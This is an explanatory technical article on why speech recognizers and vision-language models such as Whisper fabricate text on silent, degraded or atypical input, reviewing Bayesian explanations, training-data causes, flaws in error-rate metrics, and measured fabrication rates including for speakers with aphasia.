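# Why AI models fabricate more when their input is sparse, atypical or uninformative

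## How a model can produce text its input does not support

A conditional generator is a model that produces text one piece at a time from an input such as a recording, a photograph, a scanned page or a set of medical notes. Most current speech recognizers, image-description apps and automatic summarizers work this way, as does a growing share of text-recognition software. Their output is nearly always fluent, but some of it has no basis in the input, such as a sentence nobody spoke or a name that appears nowhere on the page. Most researchers call this hallucination. The narrower term fabrication excludes ordinary misreading, where the model misidentifies something that is in the input.

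### From input to text

Whisper, the speech recognition model that OpenAI released in 2022, makes a convenient example because its design is public and people still use it widely. As Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, describe it, the model has two parts. An encoder takes 30 seconds of audio in the form of a spectrogram, a grid of how much energy the sound has at each pitch from moment to moment, and turns it into a long series of numbers. A decoder then writes the transcript in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Improving Rare-Word Recognition of Whisper in Zero-Shot Settings* (2025) gives the two steps as equations:

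h = E(A)

pᵢ = P(yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁, h, c)

Here A is the spectrogram, E the encoder and h its output. The decoder computes pᵢ, a probability for every possible next token yᵢ, from the tokens already written, the encoded audio h, and a few control tokens c that specify the language and the task. The software picks a token, usually the most probable one, adds it to the text and runs the decoder again, until it picks an end marker. A vision-language model (VLM), a language model that also takes images as input, works the same way with an image encoder.

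The second equation does not require the output to depend on h. If the encoded audio carries little information, the decoder can still compute usable probabilities from the text so far, because it has learned what transcripts tend to look like. Radford and colleagues call it "an audio-conditional language model", and they also trained it on preceding text, hoping that it would learn to resolve ambiguous audio from context.

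Early versions of OpenAI's Whisper wrote plausible but almost always incorrect names for the people speaking. Many transcripts in the training data had included the speaker's name, which nobody can normally work out from 30 seconds of audio. The team removed this behavior by briefly training the model further on transcripts without speaker names. In Whisper's model card, OpenAI hypothesizes that the model fabricates text more generally because it mixes predicting the next word with transcribing the audio.

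### Expectation against evidence

Bayes' rule makes that mixture precise. For an input x and a possible output y,

P(y | x) = P(x | y) P(y) / Σ P(x | y′) P(y′)

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y′. P(y) is the prior, meaning how probable the output is before the input comes into account. P(x | y) is the likelihood, meaning how probable this input would be if y were the right output. A decoder does not carry out this calculation. Training pushes its probabilities towards P(y | x) as it stands in the training data, though, and that quantity obeys the rule, so the rule is a fair guide to a well-trained decoder on inputs like those it learned from.

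Suppose a short stretch of audio has only three possible transcripts: a common phrase (prior 0.70), a rare phrase (0.25) and nothing (0.05). The table gives the result for four kinds of evidence. The likelihoods need not add up to one, because only their ratios matter.

| Evidence | Likelihoods (common, rare, nothing) | Common phrase | Rare phrase | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, for the rare phrase | 0.001, 0.9, 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.997 | 0.0002 |
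| None either way | equal | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Weak, for the rare phrase | 1, 2, 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.004 |
| Silence, correctly understood | 0.001, 0.001, 0.9 | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.98 |

When the evidence is clear, the prior hardly affects the outcome. The rare phrase scores 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 and the common one scores 0.70 × 0.001 = 0.0007, so the rare phrase wins despite its lower prior.

When the input fits every candidate output equally well, the model's output probabilities equal its prior. If the prior gives a common phrase a probability of 70%, a decoder that samples from these probabilities will write the phrase 70% of the time, but a decoder that always picks the most probable output will write it every time. This probably helps to explain why speech recognizers such as Whisper fall back on a small set of phrases.

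In the third row, the audio favours the rare phrase by two to one, but the common phrase still wins by 0.58 to 0.41. The audio would have to favour the rare phrase by more than 0.70/0.25, or 2.8 to one, to overturn the prior. If someone says the rare phrase into a bad microphone, the model will therefore transcribe the common one. If they say the common phrase, the transcript will be correct, and they won't learn how little the audio contributed to it.

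Experiments on simpler networks suggest that this drift towards the prior is fairly general. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, trained classifiers and regression models on eight datasets and tested them on inputs further and further from the training data, such as rotated digits, noisy photographs and sketches. The predictions moved towards a single value, close to the best guess a network could make without seeing the input. That guess is the constant f that minimizes the average training loss (1/N) Σ L(f, yᵢ). For a classifier, it is the frequency of each label in the training data, which is the prior.

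The same experiments suggest a mechanism. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker internal signals in the later layers, so the parts of the network that are the same for every input dominated the result. The pattern failed for some inputs, including adversarial ones (inputs altered on purpose to fool the network), and none of these networks wrote text. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) adds that other kinds of network move towards extreme values instead. It treats the drift to a default as in some respect more dangerous, because a plausible middling answer arouses less suspicion.

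### Silence is evidence

The account so far cannot explain why a model writes text when the recording is silent. People who are speaking rarely produce a recording with no sound in it, so silence is strong evidence that the right transcript is empty. In the last row of the table, it raises the probability of "nothing" from 0.05 to 0.98. An ideal reasoner with the same expectations about language would therefore write nothing.

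Fabrication on empty input must therefore have a second cause, most likely the make-up of the training data. A model can learn to give an empty transcript for silence only from examples that pair the two. Such examples are rare because people transcribe recordings of someone talking and ask questions about pictures they have.

Radford and colleagues did train Whisper on segments without speech, with a special no-speech token as the target, but they sampled those segments at a reduced rate. When they inspected their training sources, they found many transcripts that were incomplete or misaligned with the audio. They removed the poor sources they identified, but any mismatched pairs that remained would have trained the model to write words during a pause. In its model card, OpenAI also attributes Whisper's fabricated text to noisy data.

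Training examples can shape a model's fallback, the kind of answer it gives when it does not know the right one. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, gave Llama 2 7B, a small language model from Meta, further training on multiple-choice questions, some of which were beyond what the model knew. In one version of the training, the correct answers to these hard questions were spread evenly over A to D; in another, they were always B or C. The easy questions had the same mix of letters in both versions. On new questions it could not answer, the first model spread its guesses over all four letters, while the second split them between B and C.

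The team then trained a model on open trivia questions, labelling the unfamiliar ones "I don't know". The model said "I don't know" more often as new questions became less familiar. When the same number of "I don't know" labels went to questions at random, the model's answers no longer varied with familiarity. So the fallback is the model's best guess without using the input, learned from training examples where the input was no help, rather than a fixed property of the language. It can be an admission of ignorance if those examples are labelled that way. The lesson probably carries over to silence, although trivia tests memory and silence does not.

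### What the training loss leaves open

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, October 2026) puts the argument about training into mathematical form for vision-language models that answer questions about pictures they never received. It states two propositions, each of which combines some firm mathematics with a more speculative reading.

Let V be an image, Q a question about it and A the answer. Standard training minimizes the average of −log p(A | Q, V), which is a measure of how surprising the correct answers are to the model. The lowest possible value is H(A | Q, V), the uncertainty about the answer that remains once one knows both question and image. A model that makes no use of the image can at best learn how answers depend on questions, and its loss is then H(A | Q). The difference between the two is Proposition 1:

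H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, or how much the image reveals about the answer beyond what the question already reveals. Suppose 95% of the bananas in a dataset are yellow and the rest are green. If a model ignores the image and assigns exactly those odds, its loss per question about banana colour is only about 0.20 units higher than that of a model that uses the image. For a question whose two answers are equally common, the difference rises to 0.69.

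The equation is proved, assuming the model is flexible enough to represent any pattern of answers. It shows that a low loss does not guarantee that a model uses its images. Ahmed and colleagues note that it does not show that training will produce a model that ignores them. They expect training to favor such a model because the language half of a VLM is already trained and leaves the visual half little error to learn from, but this is a hypothesis.

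They also do not measure I(A; V | Q). They report instead that, for 46% of their benchmark questions, at least one of five commercial models answered correctly with the image removed. On the multiple-choice questions the figure was 61%, below the roughly 70% that five models would have reached by guessing at random. The gain in accuracy from seeing the image is more informative. It ranged from 1 percentage point in one domain to 77 in another, so the incentive to use the image evidently depends heavily on the subject.

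Proposition 2 concerns inputs that training never includes. The loss is defined as an average over training examples. If every example has the correct image, no term in that average depends on what the model does with a blank image (written ∅) or an unrelated one. Two models that agree on every training example therefore have the same loss, even if they differ completely on blank images.

The decoder must still produce some probabilities for a blank image, and here the assumption comes in. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that the model answers as if it had averaged over the pictures that usually accompany such a question:

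p(a | q, ∅) = ∫ p(a | q, v) p̂(v | q) dv ≈ p(a | q, v*)

In this formula, p̂(v | q) is a learned expectation about which images go with question q, and v* is the most likely of them. The approximation on the right also assumes that the expectation concentrates on one typical image. If the formula and this assumption both hold, a model asked about a missing chest X-ray describes the X-ray that normally accompanies such questions. People tend to collect and ask about images that show something remarkable, so the invented X-ray would be biased towards showing disease. This explanation fits the second row of the table, but nobody has derived it from the workings of a real network.

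In one of their experiments, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open VLM from Alibaba, answered as though the picture supported the question in 45% of cases where the picture was blank or wrong. After further training on valid images alone, the rate rose to 96%. Adding examples whose correct answer is to decline lowers it sharply. Proposition 2 allows for this rise but does not predict it. The extra training used short, direct answers, and merely instructing the original model to answer directly raised its rate to 90%, so format may account for much of the effect. The automated judge also overcounts, according to the team's comparison with human labels, so these rates are probably too high.

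### Kinds of input and kinds of wrong output

Uninformative input, such as silence or a blank picture, provides no evidence about which content is right. An illegible patch on a scanned page is also uninformative, but something was once written there, so the model should mark the text as unreadable instead of leaving an empty line. Degraded input, such as a blurred photograph of a medicine label, carries only a weak signal. Atypical input carries a signal that is clear to a suitable listener or reader but rare in the training data. For example, a man who stutters may be easy for his family to follow in a quiet room, and a misspelled word may be printed in sharp black type.

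Degrading an image brings the likelihoods closer together, which leads to the third row of the table or, with enough blur, the second. Ahmed and colleagues blurred valid images in steps and asked the unmodified Qwen model the same questions. At the heaviest blur, its accuracy fell from 45% to 23%. The share of questions it declined rose from 10% to 27%, so it still answered nearly three quarters of them. Some of the wrong answers will have been misreadings of the blurred images rather than fabrications.

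Atypical input, by contrast, does contain the evidence, but the likelihoods the model has learned do not reflect it properly, so cleaning up the recording would not help the man who stutters.

Wrong outputs can be recognition errors, rewriting or fabrication. A recognition error misreads something that is in the input, such as an "e" transcribed as a "c" because the scan is poor (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026, *When Low CER is Not Enough*). Rewriting replaces legible but unlikely text with a likelier version. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) reports that a VLM shown the typo "prbolem" will often return "problem". Fabrication adds content that has no source in the input. *When Low CER is Not Enough* reports that VLMs added people to lists of names in police-state records from Uruguay's dictatorship, even where the print was clear. Where a patch was unreadable,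 most of the VLMs compared in that paper wrote plausible words despite an instruction to mark such text as illegible. Different models wrote different words, which is good evidence that the words did not come from the page.

Rewriting can happen even when the evidence is good. Lee and colleagues printed pages with scrambled words in clean type and counted how often each system restored the original word. The rates ran from 0% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash to 59% for olmOCR-2-7B, a model built specifically for reading documents. This is consistent with Bayes' rule if the prior favors the correct word strongly enough. If a typo is a million times rarer than the correct word, the evidence must favor the typo by more than a million to one, and a network's reading of a few small letters may not be that strong. Gemini's 0% rate shows that a strong language model need not rewrite words this way.

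Some results also suggest that evidence can enter a network and then lose its influence. In *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models to fill a gap in a caption, such as the name of the game some women are playing on a beach. The words suggest volleyball, but the picture shows women playing soccer and men playing volleyball. Across four models, when a model stuck to the wrong answer that the words alone suggested, it could still confirm that the right thing was in the picture in 64 to 93% of cases, but it could reject the misleading alternative in only 16 to 30%.

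In *FADE*, Guo, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried to locate the loss inside LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open VLM. The attention layers, which gather information from the image, pushed towards the right answer even when the model answered wrongly. A band of feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately, pushed away from it. The analysis covered 50 questions, only ten of which the model answered wrongly, so the finding is very preliminary.

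Researchers define hallucination differently. In *HALAS*, a collection of human-labelled speech transcripts, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) count any text with no phonetic match in the audio as hallucination, and label endless repetition separately. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (2025) also includes serious changes of meaning but excludes repetitive nonsense. Gardella and colleagues include text that contradicts the visible page, so their definition covers a good deal of rewriting. Rates from studies with different definitions are not comparable. Sometimes the output alone is not enough to classify an error. In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) found that similar-looking errors in transcriptions of Ancient Greek and Arabic books differed in how much they depended on the image.

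### Why error rates can hide fabrication

The standard measure of a transcript is the word error rate (WER):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

The word error rate (WER) is (S + D + I) / N, where S, D and I are the numbers of substitutions, deletions and insertions needed to turn one text into the other, and N is the number of words in the correct text. The character error rate (CER) is the same calculation with characters. Both rates can exceed 100%. *Multimodal LLMs Do Not Compose Skills Optimally Across Modalities* (2025) gives the example of a system that outputs "hello world" when the correct text is "hello". One extra word divided by one correct word is a WER of 100%, and six extra characters (counting the space) divided by five correct characters is a CER of 120%. On a silent recording N is zero and both rates are undefined, so they can't measure fabrication in the case where it is easiest to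 recognize.

A more serious problem is that error rates count every edit equally. On a 300-word page, three harmless misspellings give a WER of 1%, and so does an invented three-word name in a list of suspects. On Gardella and colleagues' Uruguayan records, the best VLM had a median CER of 1.7%, against 11.9% for Tesseract, a traditional text-recognition program. Anyone choosing by median CER would pick the VLM, even though it tends to invent and swap names, because those errors barely affect the CER. Error rates can also make a transcript look worse than it is. Radford and colleagues found that formatting differences alone, such as how a reference transcript splits contractions, could account for up to half of the measured WER on some datasets.

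Barański and colleagues provide the most direct test of whether word error rate (WER) reveals fabrication. They chose 3,611 short clips from company earnings calls on which seven speech recognizers disagreed, and paid annotators to listen to the clips and mark every fabricated stretch in the seven transcripts. Fabrications appeared in transcripts with a WER as low as 6.25%, or one word in sixteen, and the WERs of transcripts with and without fabrication overlapped heavily. The team also measured how well various scores identified the transcripts containing fabrication, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Most of the error-based and meaning-based scores were between 0.7 and 0.8, with character error rate slightly ahead of WER. A high error rate is therefore a reason to suspect fabrication in a set of recordings, but when a study of stuttered or accented speech reports only WER,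 readers cannot tell misheard words from invented ones.

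## Speech recognition on recordings with no speech

When nobody speaks in a recording, the correct transcript is empty, so almost every word the software writes is a fabrication. Researchers can easily count these fabrications without a reference text or annotators to tell invented words from misheard ones. The few exceptions include "meow" for a cat, which is closer to a description of the sound.

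### What Whisper writes when nobody speaks

The group that later built the HALAS collection ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 non-speech files for *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025). More than 80% were ten-second YouTube clips from AudioSet, and the rest were sound effects, artificial noise and pure silence. The team used the collections' labels to remove clips with voices or music, told Whisper to expect English, and ignored outputs that contained only punctuation. Whisper still wrote words for 121,378 files, or 40.3%.

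"Thank you" made up 24.8% of these fabrications and "thanks for watching" another 10.3%. The ten most common outputs made up half. Further down the list is "subtitles by the amara org community", a credit from a volunteer subtitling site. These phrases suggest that the training data included video subtitles. Subtitlers often put a thank-you or a credit on screen while the soundtrack has only music or noise, which would pair those words with audio without speech.

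About a third of the fabrications, though, were not stock phrases but texts that appeared only once in the entire experiment. The team had switched off random sampling, so this variety must come from differences between the recordings. The sound does affect the text, then, though seldom in a way that a listener could follow. Among the examples in Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, a rooster was transcribed as "i'm the best" and a car horn as "the train is coming up".

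Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, found that a simple classifier could predict from the encoder's output alone which speechless clips would result in text that passed Whisper's built-in filter. The classifier's average score for large-v3 was 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The encoder evidently represents some noises in a way that makes the decoder more likely to write text.

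### Length, noise and silence

Barański and colleagues cut or joined 200 of their files to fixed lengths and found that shorter recordings did not always lead to more fabrication, so fabrication does not simply increase as the signal shrinks. The last two columns of the table split the fabrication rates by whether the text was one of the 30 most common fabrications.

| Length of recording | Any fabricated words | One of the 30 common phrases | Other text |
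|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 52.1% | 44% | 8% |
| 10 seconds | 11.6% | 5% | 6% |
| 20 seconds | 27.4% | 13% | 14% |
| 30 seconds | 62.3% | 53% | 10% |

The recordings contain no information about words at any length. A longer recording gives more evidence that nobody is speaking, which could explain the fall from one second to ten but can't explain the rise from ten seconds to thirty.

Nearly all of the variation comes from the stock phrases. Whisper pads short recordings with silence to 30 seconds, so a one-second clip becomes a brief sound followed by a long silence, while a 30-second clip is noise throughout. Both patterns may have been common in the training data where subtitles contained credits and thanks, but nobody seems to have tested this.

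These numbers may not hold for other recordings. Whisper fabricated text on 70.5% of these 200 files at their original length, compared with 40.3% for the full collection. The same team also ran 8,272 AudioSet clips that were originally ten seconds long. The average rate across six categories of sound was about 41%, compared with 11.6% for the files that had been cut or joined to that length. The dip at ten seconds may therefore reflect those 200 files, or the editing, more than ten-second recordings in general.

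Whisper also fabricates words more often on noise than on near-silence. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) tested three OpenAI versions of Whisper on 42 clips of faint room tone and 1,168 clips of other sounds whose labels rule out voices. Large-v3 produced words on 61.9% of the near-silent clips and 89.9% of the others. The older large-v2 did so on 85.7% and 98.8%, and the faster turbo version on 59.5% and 80.7%. All three produced some text on every clip, even if only a full stop.

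The gap between large-v3 and turbo on silence is one clip out of only 42. The gap between silence and noise is much larger, and all three versions fabricate words less often on silence. That fits the argument that silence is evidence for an empty transcript, since speech is more plausible amid a hum or a clatter. The rate on silence, the emptiest input, is still very high. Zolkepli's figure for music is higher than either, at 97.0% for large-v3, but some of those tracks may contain singing, so some of the words may be real.

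### Gaps around real speech

Most recordings that people transcribe do contain speech, with pauses before, after and within it. To imitate such recordings, Barański and colleagues took 80 clips of about ten seconds that Whisper transcribed correctly and added noise at the beginning, the end or both. They detected fabrication in 0.3% of the transcripts with one second of added noise, 11.9% with ten seconds, 27.8% with twenty and 44.5% with thirty. The main version of the test left the speech itself unchanged, so the added noise must have caused the new errors. The rates changed little when noise also ran under the speech.

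The increase was steepest once a recording became longer than 30 seconds, the most that Whisper processes at a time. The software processes longer recordings in several windows, one of which may contain no speech. It can also pass the text of one window on to the next, which probably encourages repetition. At the longest setting, about three quarters of the detected cases contained loops, in which the model writes the same fragment repeatedly.

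Replacing the noise with silence lowered the overall fabrication rate slightly, from 21.1% to 17.1%, but changed what Whisper wrote. Two thirds of the fabrications around silence included a stock phrase, compared with about a fifth of those around noise, where loops dominated.

These rates are probably too low in one respect, because the team counted only loops and phrases from a filtered list. The count missed one-off inventions and the most common fabrication, "thank you", which was left off the list because people say it so often. The rates are probably also inflated by the choice of added noise, which came from the same 200 files that made Whisper fabricate unusually often.

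Other recognizers handle gaps better. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) inserted silence at a random point in each recording, equal to 25, 50 or 75% of its length. Word error rate rose almost in proportion to the amount of silence for Whisper and IBM's Granite, but hardly at all for Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR or NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen. The inserted silence removed no words, so the extra errors must come from how a model handles the gap. Word error rate alone doesn't show whether the model invented words there or dropped real ones nearby.

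Granite, Qwen3-ASR and Canary-Qwen all use a large language model as their decoder, which gives them strong expectations about text. Not all three did badly, so strong expectations are not enough to cause poor performance. Ginjala and colleagues point instead to how heavily a system compresses the audio before it reaches the language model, since Granite compresses it most. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the models also differ in their training data.

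### Why published rates disagree

Published fabrication rates for unmodified Whisper large-v3 on large collections of speechless audio range from about 21% to almost 100%. Much of this variation comes from differences in what researchers count as fabrication, which filters they leave on and which recordings they use.

Whisper's standard software includes a filter for silence. The decoder estimates the probability that the recording contains no speech. The software discards the text only if this probability is above 0.6 and the average log-probability of the written tokens is below −1 (a typical probability of less than 37% per token). Aparin and colleagues explain that fabricated text often passes this filter because the model is confident in the text and estimates a low probability of no speech.

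Three teams have tested large-v3 on UrbanSound8K, a set of 8,732 city sounds lasting up to four seconds, but they used different rules for what counts as a fabrication. Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025), in *Calm-Whisper*, counted any output. Aparin and colleagues counted clips that the two-part filter did not reject. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala counted any text that remained after a filter they describe as using the no-speech probability alone.

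| Study | What counts as a fabrication | Rate on UrbanSound8K |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Any output | 99.97% |
| Aparin and colleagues | The two-part filter does not reject the clip | about 96% |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | Text left after the no-speech test | 76.08% |

The threshold setting also affects how often the model fabricates text. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala varied it on Whisper medium, a smaller version, and averaged the results over three sets of non-speech sounds. The same model fabricated text on 13% of clips at a threshold of 0.4 and on 43% at 0.7. The stricter setting, 0.4, makes the filter discard more genuine speech, though in this test it discarded less than 1%.

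The rate that applies in practice depends on the software around the model. Zolkepli notes that vLLM, a program companies use to run models on their servers, offers neither of the filter's settings. The unfiltered rates are therefore a better guide to systems that use vLLM.

Some studies count a lone full stop as fabricated output, while others count only words. For Zolkepli's silent clips, the first method gives a rate of 100% and the second gives 61.9%. Barański and colleagues set the language to English, while Zolkepli had Whisper detect it automatically. Whisper's stock phrases differ between languages, and common ones include the Russian for "to be continued" and the Malay for "thanks for watching". Neither study measured how much the language setting changes the overall rate.

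The same fabrication rate can describe very different transcripts. On UrbanSound8K, Wang and colleagues found that Whisper transcribed 55.2% of the clips as the single word "so", and that only 8.5% of the fabrications were longer than five tokens. A stray "so" is a nuisance to whoever edits the transcript, but an invented sentence can change what a reader believes someone said.

Finally, researchers choose their audio in different ways. Zolkepli collected 4,421 real recordings in which a separate speech detector had found no speech. Large-v3 wrote words on practically all of them, as expected, because he had picked recordings on which it failed. Large-v2 and turbo also wrote words on all of them, which is more informative because the selection did not guarantee it.

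In 53.6% of these cases, large-v3's output exactly matched an entry in a list of 40,891 known fabrications in 100 languages. The match may be partly circular, because most of the list comes from outputs that Barański and colleagues gathered largely from AudioSet, which also supplied most of Zolkepli's recordings.

### How clean test sets hide the problem

Zolkepli's search for failures also shows why developers can overlook them. He ran large-v3 on 8,000 clips from each of seven collections and kept a clip if the model repeated a token at least six times in a row or wrote words where the speech detector found no speech.

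| Collection | Kind of recording | Share of clips kept |
|---|---|---|
| AudioSet | YouTube clips with heavy background noise | 54.70% |
| AMI | Meetings recorded with distant microphones | 2.94% |
| GigaSpeech | Podcasts and YouTube, cut to the speech | 0.41% |
| Earnings-22 | Company conference calls | 0.39% |
| People's Speech, "dirty" part | Clean audio with unreliable transcripts | 0.11% |
| VoxPopuli | Parliamentary speeches | 0.05% |
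| People's Speech, clean part | Curated read speech | 0.01% |

The lowest figure is one clip out of 8,000. A developer who tested only on curated read speech would conclude that Whisper almost never fabricates.

Zolkepli says that recording quality predicts how many failures a dataset yields, but his comparison of AudioSet and GigaSpeech suggests that the more specific cause is the amount of audio without speech. Both datasets contain YouTube audio, yet AudioSet yields over a hundred times as many failures. GigaSpeech keeps only the parts of its recordings where someone is talking, which removes most of the audio in which Whisper could invent speech. Trimming recordings this way also helps explain why training data contain so few empty transcripts.

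The yields are not ordinary fabrication rates, because a clip full of speech cannot meet the first of Zolkepli's criteria, whatever the model does, and an invented phrase in the middle of a real sentence meets neither. The table therefore shows how rarely standard collections contain clips where this kind of failure can occur, but not that Whisper accurately transcribes the speech in them.

### Other designs and newer models

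According to OpenAI's *speech to text* guide, OpenAI will shut down its hosted version of Whisper, along with the GPT-4o transcription models that followed it, on February 26, 2027, in favour of a newer model called gpt-transcribe. But anyone can still run Whisper on their own computer, and Zolkepli puts downloads of large-v3 at about 4.6 million a month.

Larger models do not reliably fabricate less. Under Aparin and colleagues' rule, the small version of Whisper fabricated text on 67% of UrbanSound8K clips, compared with about 96% for large-v3. On FSD50K, another collection of everyday sounds, the small version fabricated more often than large-v3, at 82% compared with 75%.

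The design of the decoder seems to matter more. Wang and colleagues compared Whisper large-v3 with Conformer-CTC, a recognizer that doesn't predict text from what it has already written. Conformer-CTC produced output on only 13.52% of the UrbanSound8K clips. This supports the view that Whisper's decoder, which does predict text this way, is a large part of the problem, although the two systems were also trained on different data.

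OpenAI tested one of its newer transcription models on background noise and on audio with silent intervals, and reports about 90% fewer hallucinations than Whisper v2 and about 70% fewer than its earlier GPT-4o transcription models. Those figures imply that the GPT-4o models fabricated roughly a third as often as Whisper v2. OpenAI gives no absolute rates, so outsiders can't tell how many fabrications remain.

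Audio-language models, which answer questions about sound as well as transcribing it, also invent speech. The appendix to *MECAT* (Niu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists what 17 models produced when asked to describe the speech in two silent clips. Twelve described speech in at least one clip. Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, a small open model, quoted a voice saying "I'm gonna be a daddy". Audio Flamingo 3, from NVIDIA, reported someone saying "Thank you" in both clips, the phrase Whisper most often invents. Two more models described other sounds, such as a guitar or a drum set.

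Results from the larger commercial models were mixed. Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly reported no speech on the first clip, but on the second it described an urgent, hushed male voice "delivering a dramatic monologue". Gemini 3 Flash invented speech on both, including a man counting in Spanish before a guitar began to play. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni-Flash-1201 reported no speech on either clip. These results show that a strong recent model can still invent a speaker, though two clips are far too few to conclude that Google's older models are better. The request also presupposed that there was speech to describe, which may have made fabrication more likely.

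Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar but larger test in *HalluAudio*, asking models "What does the speaker say in the recording?" about 192 noise recordings. Of the eleven models they tested on speech, ten answered fewer than 9% of these questions correctly, including GPT-4o-Audio (6.04%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (2.14%). The other model, the open model Llama-Omni2, answered 99.93% correctly.

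The Gemini figure is odd because Zhao and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to answer on most of their other speech tasks, and refusing was the right response to a question about a speaker who doesn't exist. Either this question didn't trigger the model's usual refusals or the automatic scoring missed some of them, so a low score here is not a precise measure of fabrication.

For models released later in 2026, the closest evidence comes from *MISHAP-Bench* (2026), which uses questions that assume things the audio does not support, rather than silent recordings. Of the ten models tested, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Qwen2.5-Omni had the lowest overall hallucination rates, but each still hallucinated in more than 30% of its responses. Qwen2.5-Omni's rate is low partly because it declined to answer about three quarters of the knowledge questions on speech and everyday sounds. No public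 test yet appears to measure how often the newest commercial models invent words on a large set of silent recordings.

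## Speech recognition for people with aphasia

Aphasia is a language disorder caused by brain damage, most often from a stroke. Some people with aphasia struggle to get words out and speak in short phrases with long pauses. Others speak fluently but use wrong or made-up words. Recordings of people with aphasia can therefore contain both long stretches without speech and speech unlike the training data. Aphasia often affects writing and typing too, so people who have it may rely on speech recognition more than most.

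*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) was the first large outside study of Whisper's fabrications, and it compared people with and without aphasia. The main tests ran in April and May 2023, with follow-ups in December 2023 and January 2024, so the figures describe OpenAI's hosted Whisper service as it was then.

### Comparing two runs

The recordings came from AphasiaBank, a research archive of interviews with people with aphasia and a control group without it. Interviewers give everyone much the same tasks, such as retelling Cinderella or describing a series of pictures. The recordings come with human transcripts. Only researchers can access the archive, so Whisper probably was not trained on it. The study used almost 40 hours of speech from 437 people, cut into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each. Of these, 5,335 came from people with aphasia and 7,805 from the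 control group.

To find fabrications, the team ran every segment through Whisper twice. They reasoned that words based on the audio should come out the same both times, while invented words would often change. They then reviewed by hand the segments where the two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than the human transcript.

In one segment, the speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter". Both runs began "Take the bread and add butter", which is a recognition error. The first run then added text about softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the second added text about sticks dipped in egg wash, neither of which had any basis in the recording.

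The team did not expect such different fabrications, because they had set Whisper's randomness to its minimum. A likely reason for the differences is that Whisper's standard decoding procedure raises the randomness again when a first attempt looks repetitive or improbable.

The review confirmed fabrications in 187 segments, or 1.4%. Whisper fabricated text in both runs for 125 of them and in only one run for the other 62.

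The true number is probably higher, because the method misses any fabrication that was identical in both runs, which is most likely with stock phrases such as "thank you." The team also left out text in other languages because they lacked the resources to check whether anyone had spoken it. The timing of the runs may also have affected the comparison between groups. The two runs were 32 days apart for the control group but only five days apart for people with aphasia. If OpenAI changed the service during April, the method would have caught more fabrications in the control group.

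### What Whisper added

Whisper usually transcribed the spoken words well, then added text that nobody had said. One person, describing a picture story, said that a boy was going to take an umbrella. Whisper added several sentences, including "he didn't have a terror knife so he killed a number of people". Another speaker broke off after "Cinderella danced with the prince and", and Whisper added "Thank you for watching!"

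Koenecke and colleagues sorted the 312 transcripts with fabrications by the harm they might do. They found violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes in 19%, and invented names, relationships or illnesses, which they call inaccurate associations, in 13%. In 8%, the text suggested a false authority, for example by imitating a YouTube presenter or linking to a website. Overall, 38% fell into at least one of these categories, or roughly one in every 220 transcripts that Whisper produced.

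These categories describe the text and do not measure any harm it did. "Thank you for watching!" counts as false authority but would mislead few readers, while an invented illness in a medical record could be serious. The 8% figure for false authority is probably too low, because many of the stock phrases the method tends to miss belong in that category.

### The gap between the groups

Whisper fabricated text in 1.7% of the segments from people with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the control group (p = 0.019). The significance test appears to treat every segment as independent, although each person contributed about 30, so the evidence for a difference is probably weaker than the p-value implies. Among people of similar age, gender, race and education, the rates were 1.8% and 1.1%.

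The same five researchers later audited six commercial services, including Whisper, on 6,185 AphasiaBank segments. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports the results, which are based on transcripts from October 2023. This time, each segment contained everything a person said between two turns by the interviewer. The team confirmed that Whisper fabricated text in 56 segments, 53 of them from people with aphasia.

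The rates in the last two rows of the table are calculated from the average segment lengths and word counts in each paper. The researchers did not report these rates themselves.

| | Koenecke and colleagues: aphasia | Control | Mei and colleagues: aphasia | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segments with fabrications | 92 of 5,335 | 95 of 7,805 | 53 of 4,342 | 3 of 1,843 |
| Share of segments | 1.7% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
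| Average length | 15.5 seconds | 7.8 seconds | 38.8 seconds | 71.1 seconds |
| Average number of words | 12 | 16 | 27 | 100 |
| Affected segments per 1,000 words | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Affected segments per hour of audio | 4.0 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 0.08 |

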